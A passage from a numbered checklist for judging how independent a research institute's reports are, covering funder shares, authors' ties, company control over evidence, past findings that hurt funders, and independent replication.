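3. Estimate how much of the budget comes from that funder, and add together donors whose money has the same origin. If the institute gives names without amounts, ask it for the largest donor's share. The answer is one number, and a refusal is informative.

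4. Look up the authors and directors. Previous employers, board seats, shares and close relatives can all matter, and they will not appear in the accounts.

5. Ask who controlled the evidence. If a company supplied the data or the model, find out whether it chose what the authors saw, and whether it could remove anything before publication. A report that describes the removals deserves more trust than one that is silent about them.

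6. Search for an earlier finding that hurt a funder or a company on which the institute depends. Epoch's low score for OpenAI's o3 is the kind of result to look for. A young institute may have had no occasion to publish one, so its absence means more for a group with twenty years of reports.

7. See whether anyone with different funders and different data has reached the same result. This check takes longest and should carry the most weight. Make sure that the second group really is separate. The committee that backed the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies in 2008 was not, because the project's own science adviser sat on it.
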